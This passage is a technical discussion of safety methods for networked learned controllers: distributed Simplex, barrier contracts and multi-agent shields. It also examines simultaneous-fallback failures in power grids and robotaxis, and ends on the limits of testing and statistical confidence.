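In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) gave every device in a group, which they call an agent, its own Simplex design and connected the designs with half-shares of this kind.

The architecture uses two kinds of barrier function. An individual barrier $h_i$ covers limits on agent $i$ alone, such as the rating of a charging site's own cable. A pairwise barrier $h_{ij}$ covers a limit that two neighbours share. For the charging sites, this barrier would be the spare capacity, which is 10 MW minus their combined load. The group is in a recoverable state if none of these barriers is negative.

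For a shared limit, the barrier inequality restricts the two agents' commands jointly. It has the form $P_{ij}u_i + Q_{ij}u_j \leq b_{ij}$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the commands and the other terms depend on the current state. Mehmood and colleagues split it in two:

$$P_{ij}u_i \leq \tfrac{1}{2}b_{ij}, \qquad Q_{ij}u_j \leq \tfrac{1}{2}b_{ij}.$$

Adding the two halves gives back the original, so if each agent keeps to its own half, the pair keeps to the shared limit without negotiating. At the charging sites, $u$ is the change in load, $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ are 1, and $b_{ij}$ is the spare capacity. (A later formula in the 2020 paper, which defines each agent's permitted commands, leaves out the half. Anyone who implemented it as printed would let two agents use the same spare capacity twice.)

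The fallback picks the permitted command that raises the barriers fastest, giving most weight to those closest to zero. It assumes the neighbours' commands will be zero, because the agents don't share their plans.

Each decision module decides separately when to switch, so some agents can be in fallback while their neighbours are not. For each barrier, the module calculates $\lambda$, the most that the barrier could fall in one control step if the agents sent the worst possible commands. It switches to the fallback if any barrier is below its $\lambda$, and switches back when every barrier is above $m\lambda$, where $m$ is greater than 1 and has the same role as in BC-Simplex.

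The safety theorem states that a group that starts in a recoverable state stays safe. In any step, if either of two neighbours is running its learned controller, its switching test has already established that their shared barrier will stay positive, even if the other sends the worst possible command. If both are in fallback, each keeps to its half-share, so together they satisfy the barrier inequality. Either way, the pair ends the step in a recoverable state, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. It holds for every pair, so the whole group stays safe.

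### What the theorem assumes

The agents must be identical, with the same physical model, switching rule and fallback. City equipment is rarely identical, and Mehmood and colleagues leave mixed groups for future work. Each agent must also measure its neighbours' states accurately, and all agents must decide at the same moments. The 2020 paper treats simultaneous decisions as a simplification that designers could relax. In the journal version, which has the same title, Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022) say that the half-shares make simultaneous decisions necessary.

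The journal version also requires that the fallback always have at least one permitted command, a condition the earlier theorem omitted. The limits an agent shares with its neighbours can together rule out every command. For example, a pump might have to slow down to respect a limit shared with one neighbour and speed up to respect a limit shared with another.

Each agent also holds its command for a whole control step, so an engineer would need to add a margin for the time between decisions, as with the tank's one-minute readings.

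### Tests on robots and inverters

In the 2020 flocking test, 15 simulated robots had to move as a group while staying at least 2 units apart. A classic set of flocking rules replaced the learned controller. Without protection, the robots broke the distance limit several times before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. In a second run from the same starting positions, with the architecture protecting them, they never broke the limit, and the flock settled at around 18 seconds. The robots spent an average of 2.47 per cent of the 50-second run in fallback.

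The journal version repeated the protected run from 100 random starts and found no collisions, with 3.44 per cent of the time in fallback. Each robot could measure others within 4 units. The minimum range was 3.75 units, which is the sum of the distance two robots can close in one step, their braking distance and the required separation. A designer for a city network would likewise have to work out which other devices could affect a given device before it can respond.

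With 30 robots in the same space, 27 of 100 runs had a collision. The collisions happened because a fallback controller had no permitted command, although this occurred in only 0.02 per cent of the states in which a fallback was in control. Mehmood and colleagues then made each decision module measure the range of permitted commands its fallback had left, and switch to the fallback early when that range was small.

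| Switching rule, 30 robots | Runs with a collision, out of 100 | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 4.79% |
| Early switching, lower threshold | 1 | 6.80% |
| Early switching, higher threshold | 0 | 9.38% |

The extra time in fallback seems acceptable. However, a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce 100 runs without a collision, and no one has yet proved that the fallback always has a permitted command.

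The microgrid test ran four inverters for two seconds, disconnected from the main grid. The limits allowed voltage to fall 40 per cent below nominal or rise 20 per cent above it, a range meant for brief disturbances rather than normal service. A controller that held the power setpoints at their usual values let the voltage exceed these limits. The architecture kept the voltage within them, though each switch between controllers caused a sudden change. Every limit applied to a single inverter, so the test involved neither shared limits nor half-shares.

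### Inverters don't fit the theorem

The theorem describes each agent by the equation $\dot{x}_i = f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i$, in which an agent's state $x_i$ changes only with its own state and its own command. This suits robots, since one robot's acceleration doesn't move another. It does not suit inverters. In the microgrid model, an inverter's voltage depends on its reactive power, which is

$$Q_i = v_i\sum_{j} v_j\,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}).$$

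Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the voltages of the inverter and a neighbour, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference between their phase angles, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the line between them. A neighbour can therefore push an inverter towards its limit whatever command the inverter sends. The journal version keeps both the theorem and the inverter model, so the mismatch remains. The microgrid result is supported only by a short simulation, without a proof. It may be possible to close the gap, because the inverters already measure their neighbours' states and could allow for the neighbours' influence over a control step of 0.01 seconds.

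The method for computing the microgrid's barriers comes from *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019), in which Kundu, Nandanoori and colleagues do include this coupling. They first compute a barrier for each inverter as if it were alone, which gives it a certified set of states. They then look for a control rule under which the barrier never decreases at the edge of that set, as long as every neighbour is inside its own set. If all the inverters satisfy this condition, none can leave its set. Mehmood and colleagues do not show that their fallback satisfies this condition.

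In a four-inverter example, larger certified sets required stronger control, but the control could be weaker if each inverter also used its neighbours' measurements. Kundu and colleagues approximated the power-flow equations with polynomials, so the certificate applies to that approximation.

### Contracts between neighbours

The condition on the inverters is an assume-guarantee contract. Each subsystem guarantees something about its own behaviour, provided its assumptions about its neighbours hold.

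Here is a small invented case. The voltages of two inverters differ from nominal by $x_1$ and $x_2$ per cent, and both must stay within 5 per cent. The first changes according to

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + c\,x_2 + u_1,$$

where $c$ is the strength of the coupling and $u_1$ the control action. The second obeys the same equation with the numbers exchanged. The first inverter's contract is to stay within 5 per cent as long as the second does, and an engineer needs to check it only at the edge. With $x_1$ at 5, the worst the neighbour can do is also to be at 5, which makes the rate of change $-5 + 5c + u_1$. If $c$ is 0.6, the rate without control is −2 and the voltage moves back inside. If $c$ is 1.2, the rate is +1, so the controller must supply a correction of at least −1. These are two more inverters that are stable alone and, at the higher value of $c$, unstable together.

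Each promise depends on the other, which looks like circular reasoning. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that the safety of the whole does not follow automatically. Suppose two quantities start at zero and change at the rates $\dot{x} = \sqrt{|y|}$ and $\dot{y} = \sqrt{|x|}$. If $y$ stays at zero, so does $x$, and vice versa, so both conditional promises hold. But $x = y = t^2/4$ also satisfies both equations, and in that solution both quantities leave zero at the same time.

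To exclude such cases, the proofs require that a small change in the state never cause a disproportionate change in how fast the state moves. The square root violates this condition near zero. When the condition holds, checking the edges is enough. Equipment that switches on and off also violates it and needs a different proof. For controllers that act in steps, *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) avoids circular reasoning by making each guarantee depend only on what has already happened. Each subsystem guarantees to stay within its limits for one more step if its neighbours have stayed within theirs so far. If all the subsystems start within their limits, they therefore stay within them indefinitely.

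Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems*, prove that local checks never reject a safe network when its safe set consists of a separate range for each subsystem. Such a network stays within its ranges if and only if each subsystem stays within its own for everything the neighbours' ranges allow. (The ranges must also meet a technical condition on their shape, which ordinary intervals do.) They say that earlier work had proved only the "if" direction. A failed check therefore means that the network can leave its ranges. In the example with $c$ at 1.2 and no control, two voltages that are both at 5 per cent will both leave their ranges.

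The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of subsystems, which Cherkaoui Dekkaki and colleagues illustrate with a direct-current microgrid of 100 generating units. The charging sites still need a contract, because their safe set is a triangle. The contract must reduce it to a rectangle, such as one with limits of 8 MW for one site and 2 MW for the other, before the local checks can begin.

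Engineers can also write contracts between large parts of a grid. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) divides a standard model of a transmission network into three subsystems and designs their controllers separately. If an assumption is false, any guarantee that relied on it no longer applies, though others may still hold. A utility that depends on a neighbour's guarantee therefore needs to monitor whether it is being met, as well as monitoring its own equipment.

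### Letting a safe neighbour give up margin

Suppose three cars drive in a line and the middle one is too close to the leader. It has to brake, which shortens the gap behind it. If every car had to maintain its own safety margin at every moment, the middle car could not brake and the line could not recover.

Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, allow one subsystem to get worse while another improves by more. Their function $h_\ell$ has the opposite sign from the barriers above. It is zero when subsystem $\ell$ is safe and grows with the size of the violation. At each step it must satisfy

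$$h_\ell^{next} - h_\ell \leq -\Delta h_\ell + \beta_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell \beta_\ell \leq 0,$$

where $\Delta h_\ell$ is the improvement normally required and $\beta_\ell$ is an allowance. The allowances may not add up to more than zero, so one subsystem gets a positive allowance only if others accept negative ones.

Suppose the middle car's violation is 4 and its required improvement is 1.5, while the car behind has no violation. If the rear car receives an allowance of 1.5 and the middle car receives −1.5, the middle car must improve by at least 3, to 1 or less, and the rear car may worsen to 1.5. The total violation then falls from 4 to 2.5 or less. If the starting violation is within the range the method can handle, the total keeps shrinking until every car is safe.

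A subsystem that helps a neighbouring one can end up outside its own limits for a while, so the method suits limits that tolerate brief violations, like the water pressure that may dip for ten minutes. It would be a poor choice for a firefighting reserve. Designers can set a maximum violation for each subsystem.

In this predictive method, the controllers simulate several steps ahead and look for the plan with the smallest total violation. A second calculation finds the commands that do no worse than this plan and are closest to those of the learned controllers. Neighbours exchange draft plans until they agree, so the method needs no central computer. The first calculation took an average of 15 rounds. With a new decision every 0.1 seconds, that leaves less than 7 milliseconds for each round, including communication, and the second calculation also needs time.

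Ohnemus and colleagues simulated lines of 5 and 40 vehicles. Every vehicle's controller commanded twice the acceleration that the vehicle could deliver, and two vehicles started in contact with the one in front. Both lines recovered. Computing time was nearly the same for both, but that comparison assumes that all vehicles compute in parallel and excludes communication time.

In another experiment, four miniature cars ran on a track, and twice a car was made to approach the back of the line at high speed. Gaps and speeds briefly went outside their limits and then recovered, without a collision. Centralised solvers did the calculations because there were so few cars. The experiment therefore supports the safety rule but did not test the exchange of plans.

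The paper also includes a test for new members. Before a car joins, the controllers check that the predicted violations stay below each member's maximum and that the longer line can recover. A similar check could catch the household whose inverter makes a street's power supply unstable. The experiment omitted this test and let every car join, to create more extreme situations.

The method handles physical influence between subsystems, but not limits that they share. In the line of cars, each gap counts as part of the following car's state, which turns a shared limit into a local one. The two charging sites share the transformer's 10 MW limit, and Ohnemus and colleagues leave shared limits of that kind for future work.

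### Shields for learning agents

Shields, which list safe actions, are harder to design when the safety of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Suppose each of the two charging sites can charge either slowly, at 1 MW, or fast, at 8 MW. The transformer overloads only when both sites charge fast.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compares a central shield that jointly checks all the agents' actions with several smaller shields that each cover part of the state space. Both approaches kept the agents safe during training, and the smaller shields worked better as the number of agents grew. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents waste steps waiting for coordination near the border between the areas two shields cover. Its dynamic shields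 avoid this wait but ensure safety only with high probability.

A fully independent shield would permit an action only if it was safe whatever the other site did, so both sites would always charge slowly. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to solve an example with the same structure. If the second site guarantees that it will always charge slowly, the first may charge fast. Guarantees can also depend on time. For instance, one site could charge fast only in even-numbered hours and the other only in odd-numbered ones.

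*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) had already used contracts for shields, but an agent could rely only on agents earlier in a fixed order. A fixed order would suit a chain of tanks in which water flows one way, but it suits a power network less well because neighbours influence each other in both directions. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises, in which agents rely on one another, and have a computer check the whole set together before the agents use it. The check establishes that no combination of permitted actions can lead to an unsafe state, and it produces a separate list of actions for each agent. The agents stay safe during training because they try only certified contracts, favouring those that earn the most reward.

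The agents can reach the best safe behaviour only if the library of contracts includes one that permits it. The method also assumes a finite model of the environment and agents that work for a common reward. Two utilities with separate bills may not work that way. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments against a wide range of algorithm variants. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers agents that each see only part of the state. In its tests, the better of two shields prevented all collisions and still let the agents reach their targets.

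### How the methods compare

| Method | Communication while running | What it gives up | Coupling it covers | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local limits | None | All uneven sharing beyond the limits | Shared limits | Worked example only |
| Distributed Simplex Architecture | Neighbours' states at every step | Exchanges that need both agents to act together | Limits shared by pairs of identical agents | 30 simulated robots; 4 simulated inverters |
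| Contracts on local ranges | None, or neighbours' measurements | Safe states outside the ranges | Physical influence | Calculation for 100 generating units |
| Distributed predictive barriers | Many rounds of draft plans at every step | Strict limits during recovery | Physical influence, but not shared limits | 40 simulated vehicles; 4 miniature cars |
| Contract-based shields | No negotiation, but agents observe a common state | Behaviour that no contract in the library permits | Any that a finite model can represent | Six simulated environments |

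More communication generally gives controllers more freedom, but it also adds ways to fail. City networks combine features that these methods mostly treat separately. For example, the devices on a feeder share a capacity limit, influence one another's voltage, and differ in type and owner. Contract-based shields could represent all of this in principle, but the finite model they need grows very quickly with the number of devices. Telecommunications has a similar gap. In their review of that field, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) found no unified way to assure different control loops that depend on the same changing network. They propose recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and watching for changes that would invalidate the decision.

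The charging sites could combine two of the methods, using half-shares while readings are fresh and returning to 5 MW each when the link fails. If the first site is drawing 8 MW when the link fails, the second must not raise its load until the first has had time to drop to 5 MW. Both sites need to have that time stored in advance, because they cannot communicate once the link is down.

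## What happens when many fallbacks act at once

When the link between the two charging sites fails, both return to 5 MW, which is harmless on one transformer. But if a single communications failure made thousands of chargers across a region cut their load in the same second, the grid would have far more generation than it needed, even though every charger had followed its safety rule.

Simultaneous fallback occurs when many governors or protection devices take their local safe action at about the same time. A fallback that is safe for one device may not be safe for the network when a hundred thousand devices use it at once. Their combined action may exceed the network's reserves, or push the voltage or frequency past the threshold at which other devices take their own safe action. The devices can also overload any shared resource the fallback relies on, such as a team of human helpers.

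Three of the best-documented cases involve only conventional protection and control. The fourth, in San Francisco, involves learned systems.

### Germany's 50.2-hertz rule

The European grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Under requirements from 2005 and 2006, generators on Germany's low-voltage networks had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible part at the time. The rule makes sense for a single installation, because the grid has too much power at that frequency and switching off one generator reduces the excess.

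By 2011 the rule applied to a large amount of solar capacity. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on network technology, counted about 315,000 solar installations that needed new settings, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW, or an average of 29 kilowatts each. According to BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, all 9 GW could have shut down at once on a sunny day, while the European grid's balancing reserve could cover only 3 GW. The shutdown would have turned a modest surplus of power into a severe shortage. The ministry also describes a second threshold, at 49.5 hertz, where falling frequency would have disconnected another 27 GW of generators.

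Engineers identified the danger of a mass shutdown at 50.2 hertz in a study; no such shutdown had happened. To prevent one, a government ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), required network operators to change the old inverters' settings. Where an inverter allowed it, the new setting reduced its output gradually as the frequency rose. The other inverters received a new cut-off value from one of two series, which rose in steps of 0.10 hertz from 50.30 to 51.00 hertz or from 50.25 to 50.95 hertz. Operators had to distribute these values evenly over the affected capacity in each control area.

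Even if all 9 GW had needed staggered cut-offs, spreading them evenly over the 16 values would limit the loss at each step to about 560 MW, well within the reserve. Each step also shrinks the surplus, so the frequency may stop rising before it reaches the next group's threshold.

FNN estimated that the refit would take about three years and cost €65–175 million, with technicians visiting most sites. pv magazine (2014) reported that Germany had refitted 200,000 installations by August 2014, but that the work was behind schedule because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. According to Clean Energy Wire, solar inverters across Europe have had to respond to high frequency in this more gradual way since 2018, and this has already helped steady the grid in some cases.

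### Data centres in Northern Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's own protection worked correctly each time.

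Data centres ride through such voltage dips on batteries, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, transfer to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW. Conventional power equipment made the transfer, although some of the computers may well have been running AI.

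NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the line's reconnection attempts interacted with the data centres' counting rule. If the line's equipment had waited more than a minute before each later round of attempts, no minute would have contained three dips. But customers would then wait longer for power after the many faults that do clear by themselves.

The grid had no serious trouble. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a nominal 60, and voltage peaked at 7 per cent above nominal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that raises it. NERC advised utilities to study how much load they could lose this way, allow for that loss when they configure reconnection, and agree with large customers on how fast those customers may return to the grid.

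These measures did not prevent a larger repeat on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, another line failed in Northern Virginia and data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The sudden loss of load raised the voltage, which made a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history, though the figures are preliminary and the two groups add up to slightly more. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. Six days before the event, the federal regulator had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such loads by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect requirements for them to ride through disturbances until 2027.

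### Protective disconnections in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a similar chain of disconnections ended in a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, presented the official investigation in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which calls the blackout the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused it.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of oscillation between parts of the grid. Their measures also left the transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Shortly after 12:32, the voltage began to climb quickly. Relays disconnect power plants and the transformers that connect them to the grid when the voltage is too high. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those that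 remained.

The first large disconnection, at 12:32:57, removed 355 MW near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within about a second by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

Some plants disconnected earlier than they should have. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, the panel found disconnection thresholds set below the required level and relays that acted without delay. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that some relays measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joins the grid. The rules also left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while plants had to stay connected only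 up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, then operated as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers relieves a shortage, but it also reduces the power flowing through the lines, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that load shedding sometimes makes overvoltage worse.

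The sequence of disconnections is well established, but the parties still dispute who should have prevented it. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, asked for a review of protection settings to avoid "incorrect disconnections". Reuters' *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says* (2025) reported that Spanish utilities blamed the operator's planning and objected to Spanish grid operators sitting on the investigating panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that experts from two unaffected operators chaired the panel. A review by EPRI, a US research institute, paid for by two of the utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, treats the disconnections as a symptom of long-standing weakness in voltage control. It says that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other in 2025. These explanations are compatible, since weak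 control could have let the voltage rise to protection thresholds that were set too low. The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) rejects the popular claim that the collapse resulted from too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency). In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe. The contribution of rooftop solar is less certain. Manufacturers' data show that many small inverters disconnected because of high voltage, but the panel could not investigate them in depth.

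The panel recommends checking protection settings and time delays, making small solar systems stay connected during brief high voltage, and having larger generators adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. The recommendations are voluntary, but Enlit reported that Red Eléctrica responded that many were already in place or under way in Spain.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars, which rely on machine learning, treat a dark signal as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns. A car may also ask a remote employee to confirm its choice, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This precaution normally causes little trouble, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent a spike of requests. Some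 waited for answers while traffic built up around them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten employees each answer two requests a minute, and cars normally send five a minute in total, so the team has four times the capacity it needs. If a power failure raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait half an hour for an answer.

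A stopped car can also trap others. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately.

Waymo accepts that the delays added to congestion, but attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. It gives no figures for requests or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how much its cars contributed. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

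Its main technical correction is to give cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests to remote staff, but it also removes some human checks when street conditions are unusual. A company that wants to keep those checks has to reserve enough remote staff for an event that affects the whole fleet. In either case, a car needs a rule for when no answer comes, such as moving out of the traffic lane if it can do so safely.

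### When a device cannot wait

Riding through brief disturbances and staggering thresholds would have helped in all three electrical cases. But generators' settings protect them from damage, as NESO, the British system operator, notes in its account of the Iberian blackout. Staggering the settings means that some devices must stay connected at a voltage where others have already disconnected, and no device can safely stay connected above the voltage its components can withstand.

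Staggering therefore needs a gap between the highest normal voltage and the lowest damaging one. Spain's rules left a gap of at most 5 kilovolts between the highest permitted voltage and the level up to which plants had to stay connected. The panel recommends that Spain apply the European limit of 420 kilovolts, which would widen the gap to 15 or 20 kilovolts.

Time delays have a similar limit. A random delay of several seconds is too long if high voltage would destroy a component in 50 milliseconds. A device with an internal fault, such as a short circuit in its wiring, should also disconnect immediately, because waiting would add to the damage. Designers can reserve the delay for external disturbances that the device can survive.

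A battery can separate the two needs. In a data centre, it protects the computers within milliseconds, whatever happens on the grid, while the counting rule keeps the building off the grid for hours. Operators could give different sites different counts or time windows without exposing any computer to a voltage dip, as long as the batteries held enough charge for the extra transfers. Other equipment can reduce its power gradually instead of disconnecting, as newer solar inverters do.

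Some devices will have none of these options and must disconnect immediately. The grid operator then has to limit how much capacity can disconnect at the same threshold, or hold enough reserve to cover all of it. In Germany, 3 GW of reserve could have covered a third of the solar capacity that was set to disconnect at 50.2 hertz.

### Spreading out the return

Once the danger has passed, all the devices may try to reconnect together. Suppose 2,000 devices of 5 kilowatts each, such as small pumps and chargers, have disconnected. If they all reconnect at the same moment, they add 10 megawatts of load. If they reconnect over ten minutes, the load grows by an average of 16.7 kilowatts a second.

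| Rule for returning | Most load added in any one second |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 kW |
| Everyone after the same ten-minute delay | 10,000 kW |
| Evenly over ten minutes | 15 to 20 kW |
| Each after its own random delay of up to ten minutes | About 50 kW |

If every device uses the same fixed delay, like the minimum holding time that stops one governor from switching back and forth, the delay only postpones the jump. Random delays work almost as well as an exact schedule and need no communication, although by chance about ten devices may return in the busiest second. But if identical software restarts from the same random seed after a power cut, every device will calculate the same delay.

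Germany's staggered inverters must wait at least 30 seconds after the frequency falls back to their own cut-off values before reconnecting. If the frequency falls slowly, they reconnect in turn. If it falls quickly through the whole range, inverters that all use the minimum delay will reconnect close together half a minute later, so adding a random extra delay to each one would be a sensible precaution.

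Staggering reconnection does much less harm than delaying disconnection, because most equipment can safely stay off for a few more minutes. The operator can let devices that cannot wait, such as a pump feeding a nearly empty tank, reconnect first. Reconnection needs even closer control after a blackout. The Iberian panel warns that solar systems reconnecting without coordination can cause small, newly restored sections of the grid to collapse again.

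### Fallbacks that depend on the failed network

A fallback is little use if the event that triggers it also removes something it needs. A solar inverter measures frequency at its own terminals, so it can disconnect without receiving a message. A data centre's backup supply works without the grid until its fuel runs out. But a robotaxi that sends a request for help needs a mobile connection and a person who is free to answer.

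The San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The article warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or flood. Waymo attributes its delays to the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether the loss of mobile service stopped any of its cars.

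In Spain and Portugal, the transmission operators' telephone systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and generators failed, which slowed the restoration of power. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of voice and data communication that does not rely on public telecommunications networks.

Designers can check for such dependence by listing everything a fallback needs, including power, communications and people, and then crossing out anything the triggering event could make unavailable. Suppose a pumping station's fallback starts a standby pump and, if that fails, calls an operator by mobile phone. If both pumps use the same electrical feeder and the nearest phone mast has a four-hour battery, a power cut stops both pumps, and the call can get through only during the first four hours. The operator also has to reach the station while the traffic lights are out, and needs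 a portable generator once there.

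## How the whole system is tested and what regulators require

That pumping station's standby pump and the telephone call would both pass a test on an ordinary day, but they fail together only in a power cut. Engineers who test a whole city's controllers have to find such combinations among far more possibilities than anyone could try.

Suppose a water utility has 50 pumping stations, and each is either under its learned controller, in fallback, under manual control or off. The stations have $4^{50}$, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations of modes. A computer that checked a billion combinations every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, even without accounting for water levels, demand or the order in which stations changed mode.

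### What pairwise testing misses

Software engineers often test pairs instead, because many faults need only one or two conditions to appear. The 50 stations form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of modes, for a total of 19,600. A single test sets a mode for every station, so it covers one combination for each of the 1,225 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 19,600. Even if the engineers pick modes at random, the expected number of missing combinations drops below one after 154 tests.

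| Stations considered together | Combinations of modes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19,600 |
| 3 | 1,254,400 |
| 4 | 58,956,800 |
| 50 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

On the invented street of inverters with a slope of 1, any two inverters settle, and it takes four to produce growing oscillations. Suppose four particular pumping stations likewise cause trouble only when all four are run by their learned controllers. A random test has one chance in 256 of including that combination, so 154 random tests have a 45 per cent chance of including it. A compact set of 35 tests would have roughly one chance in eight of including it.

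Testing modes in pairs also misses what happens during a change of mode. If the link between the two bus-charging sites fails, they overload the transformer only when one raises its load before the other has finished reducing its own.

### Proving things about a smaller model

A simpler model can make exhaustive checking possible again. If the 50 stations were identical and fed the same main at equivalent points, only the number of stations in fallback would matter. The number of cases would fall from 10³⁰ to 23,426, which a computer can check in full. Real stations differ in size and position, so engineers would have to sort them into groups and show that the differences within each group are too small to matter.

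Engineers can also leave the neural networks out of the model. They then assume that each learned controller may send any command its governor would allow, and look for the worst result. This proof covers every future version of the neural networks, and contracts between controllers let engineers divide it among neighbouring controllers. It tends to be pessimistic, since 50 controllers will rarely all send their worst permitted command at once. It also holds only while the real network matches the model, and a closed valve was enough to invalidate the tank's switching limit.

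### What a clean record is worth

Statistical model checking uses a detailed simulator and accepts a less certain answer. The computer draws random demand, weather and equipment faults, simulates a day, and tests the run against a formula such as the pressure rule. After many runs, it reports the share that failed. To estimate that share to within $\varepsilon$, with at most a probability $\delta$ of being further out, it is enough to have

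$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs. The number is the same for 50 stations as for 5,000, although each run takes longer to compute.

An error of one percentage point is far too coarse if the utility can tolerate a failure only once in 10,000 days. In that case, the engineers hope to see no failures at all, and need to know how much a clean record proves. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has dropped to 5 per cent:

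$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. The simulated robots that had no collisions in 100 runs could therefore still have a collision rate of about 3 per cent. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the utility needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

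The trials in operating records are rarely independent. Suppose the 50 stations operate through 20 storms without a failure. Because they run the same software and face the same weather, they might all fail or all survive in a given storm. If so, the record contains only 20 independent trials, and the bound is about 14 per cent, rather than the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent trials would give.

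The bound also assumes that the controller stays the same. If the utility retrains its neural networks every month, no version has more than a month's record, and a year without failures under twelve versions cannot simply count as a year's evidence for the thirteenth. Repeated retraining also makes it more likely that a faulty controller will pass by luck. A controller that fails in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 runs. If engineers train 20 such controllers and test each one this way, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The final version therefore needs fresh tests that played no part in choosing it.

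It is also hard to make the simulated days resemble the dangerous ones. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can represent performs poorly in cascading failures and crises, which go beyond the assumptions of its training. A test generator fitted to ten quiet years of demand data has the same weakness, so thirty thousand runs from it may include no day on which the power, the telephones and the traffic lights all fail.

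### Looking for rare failures

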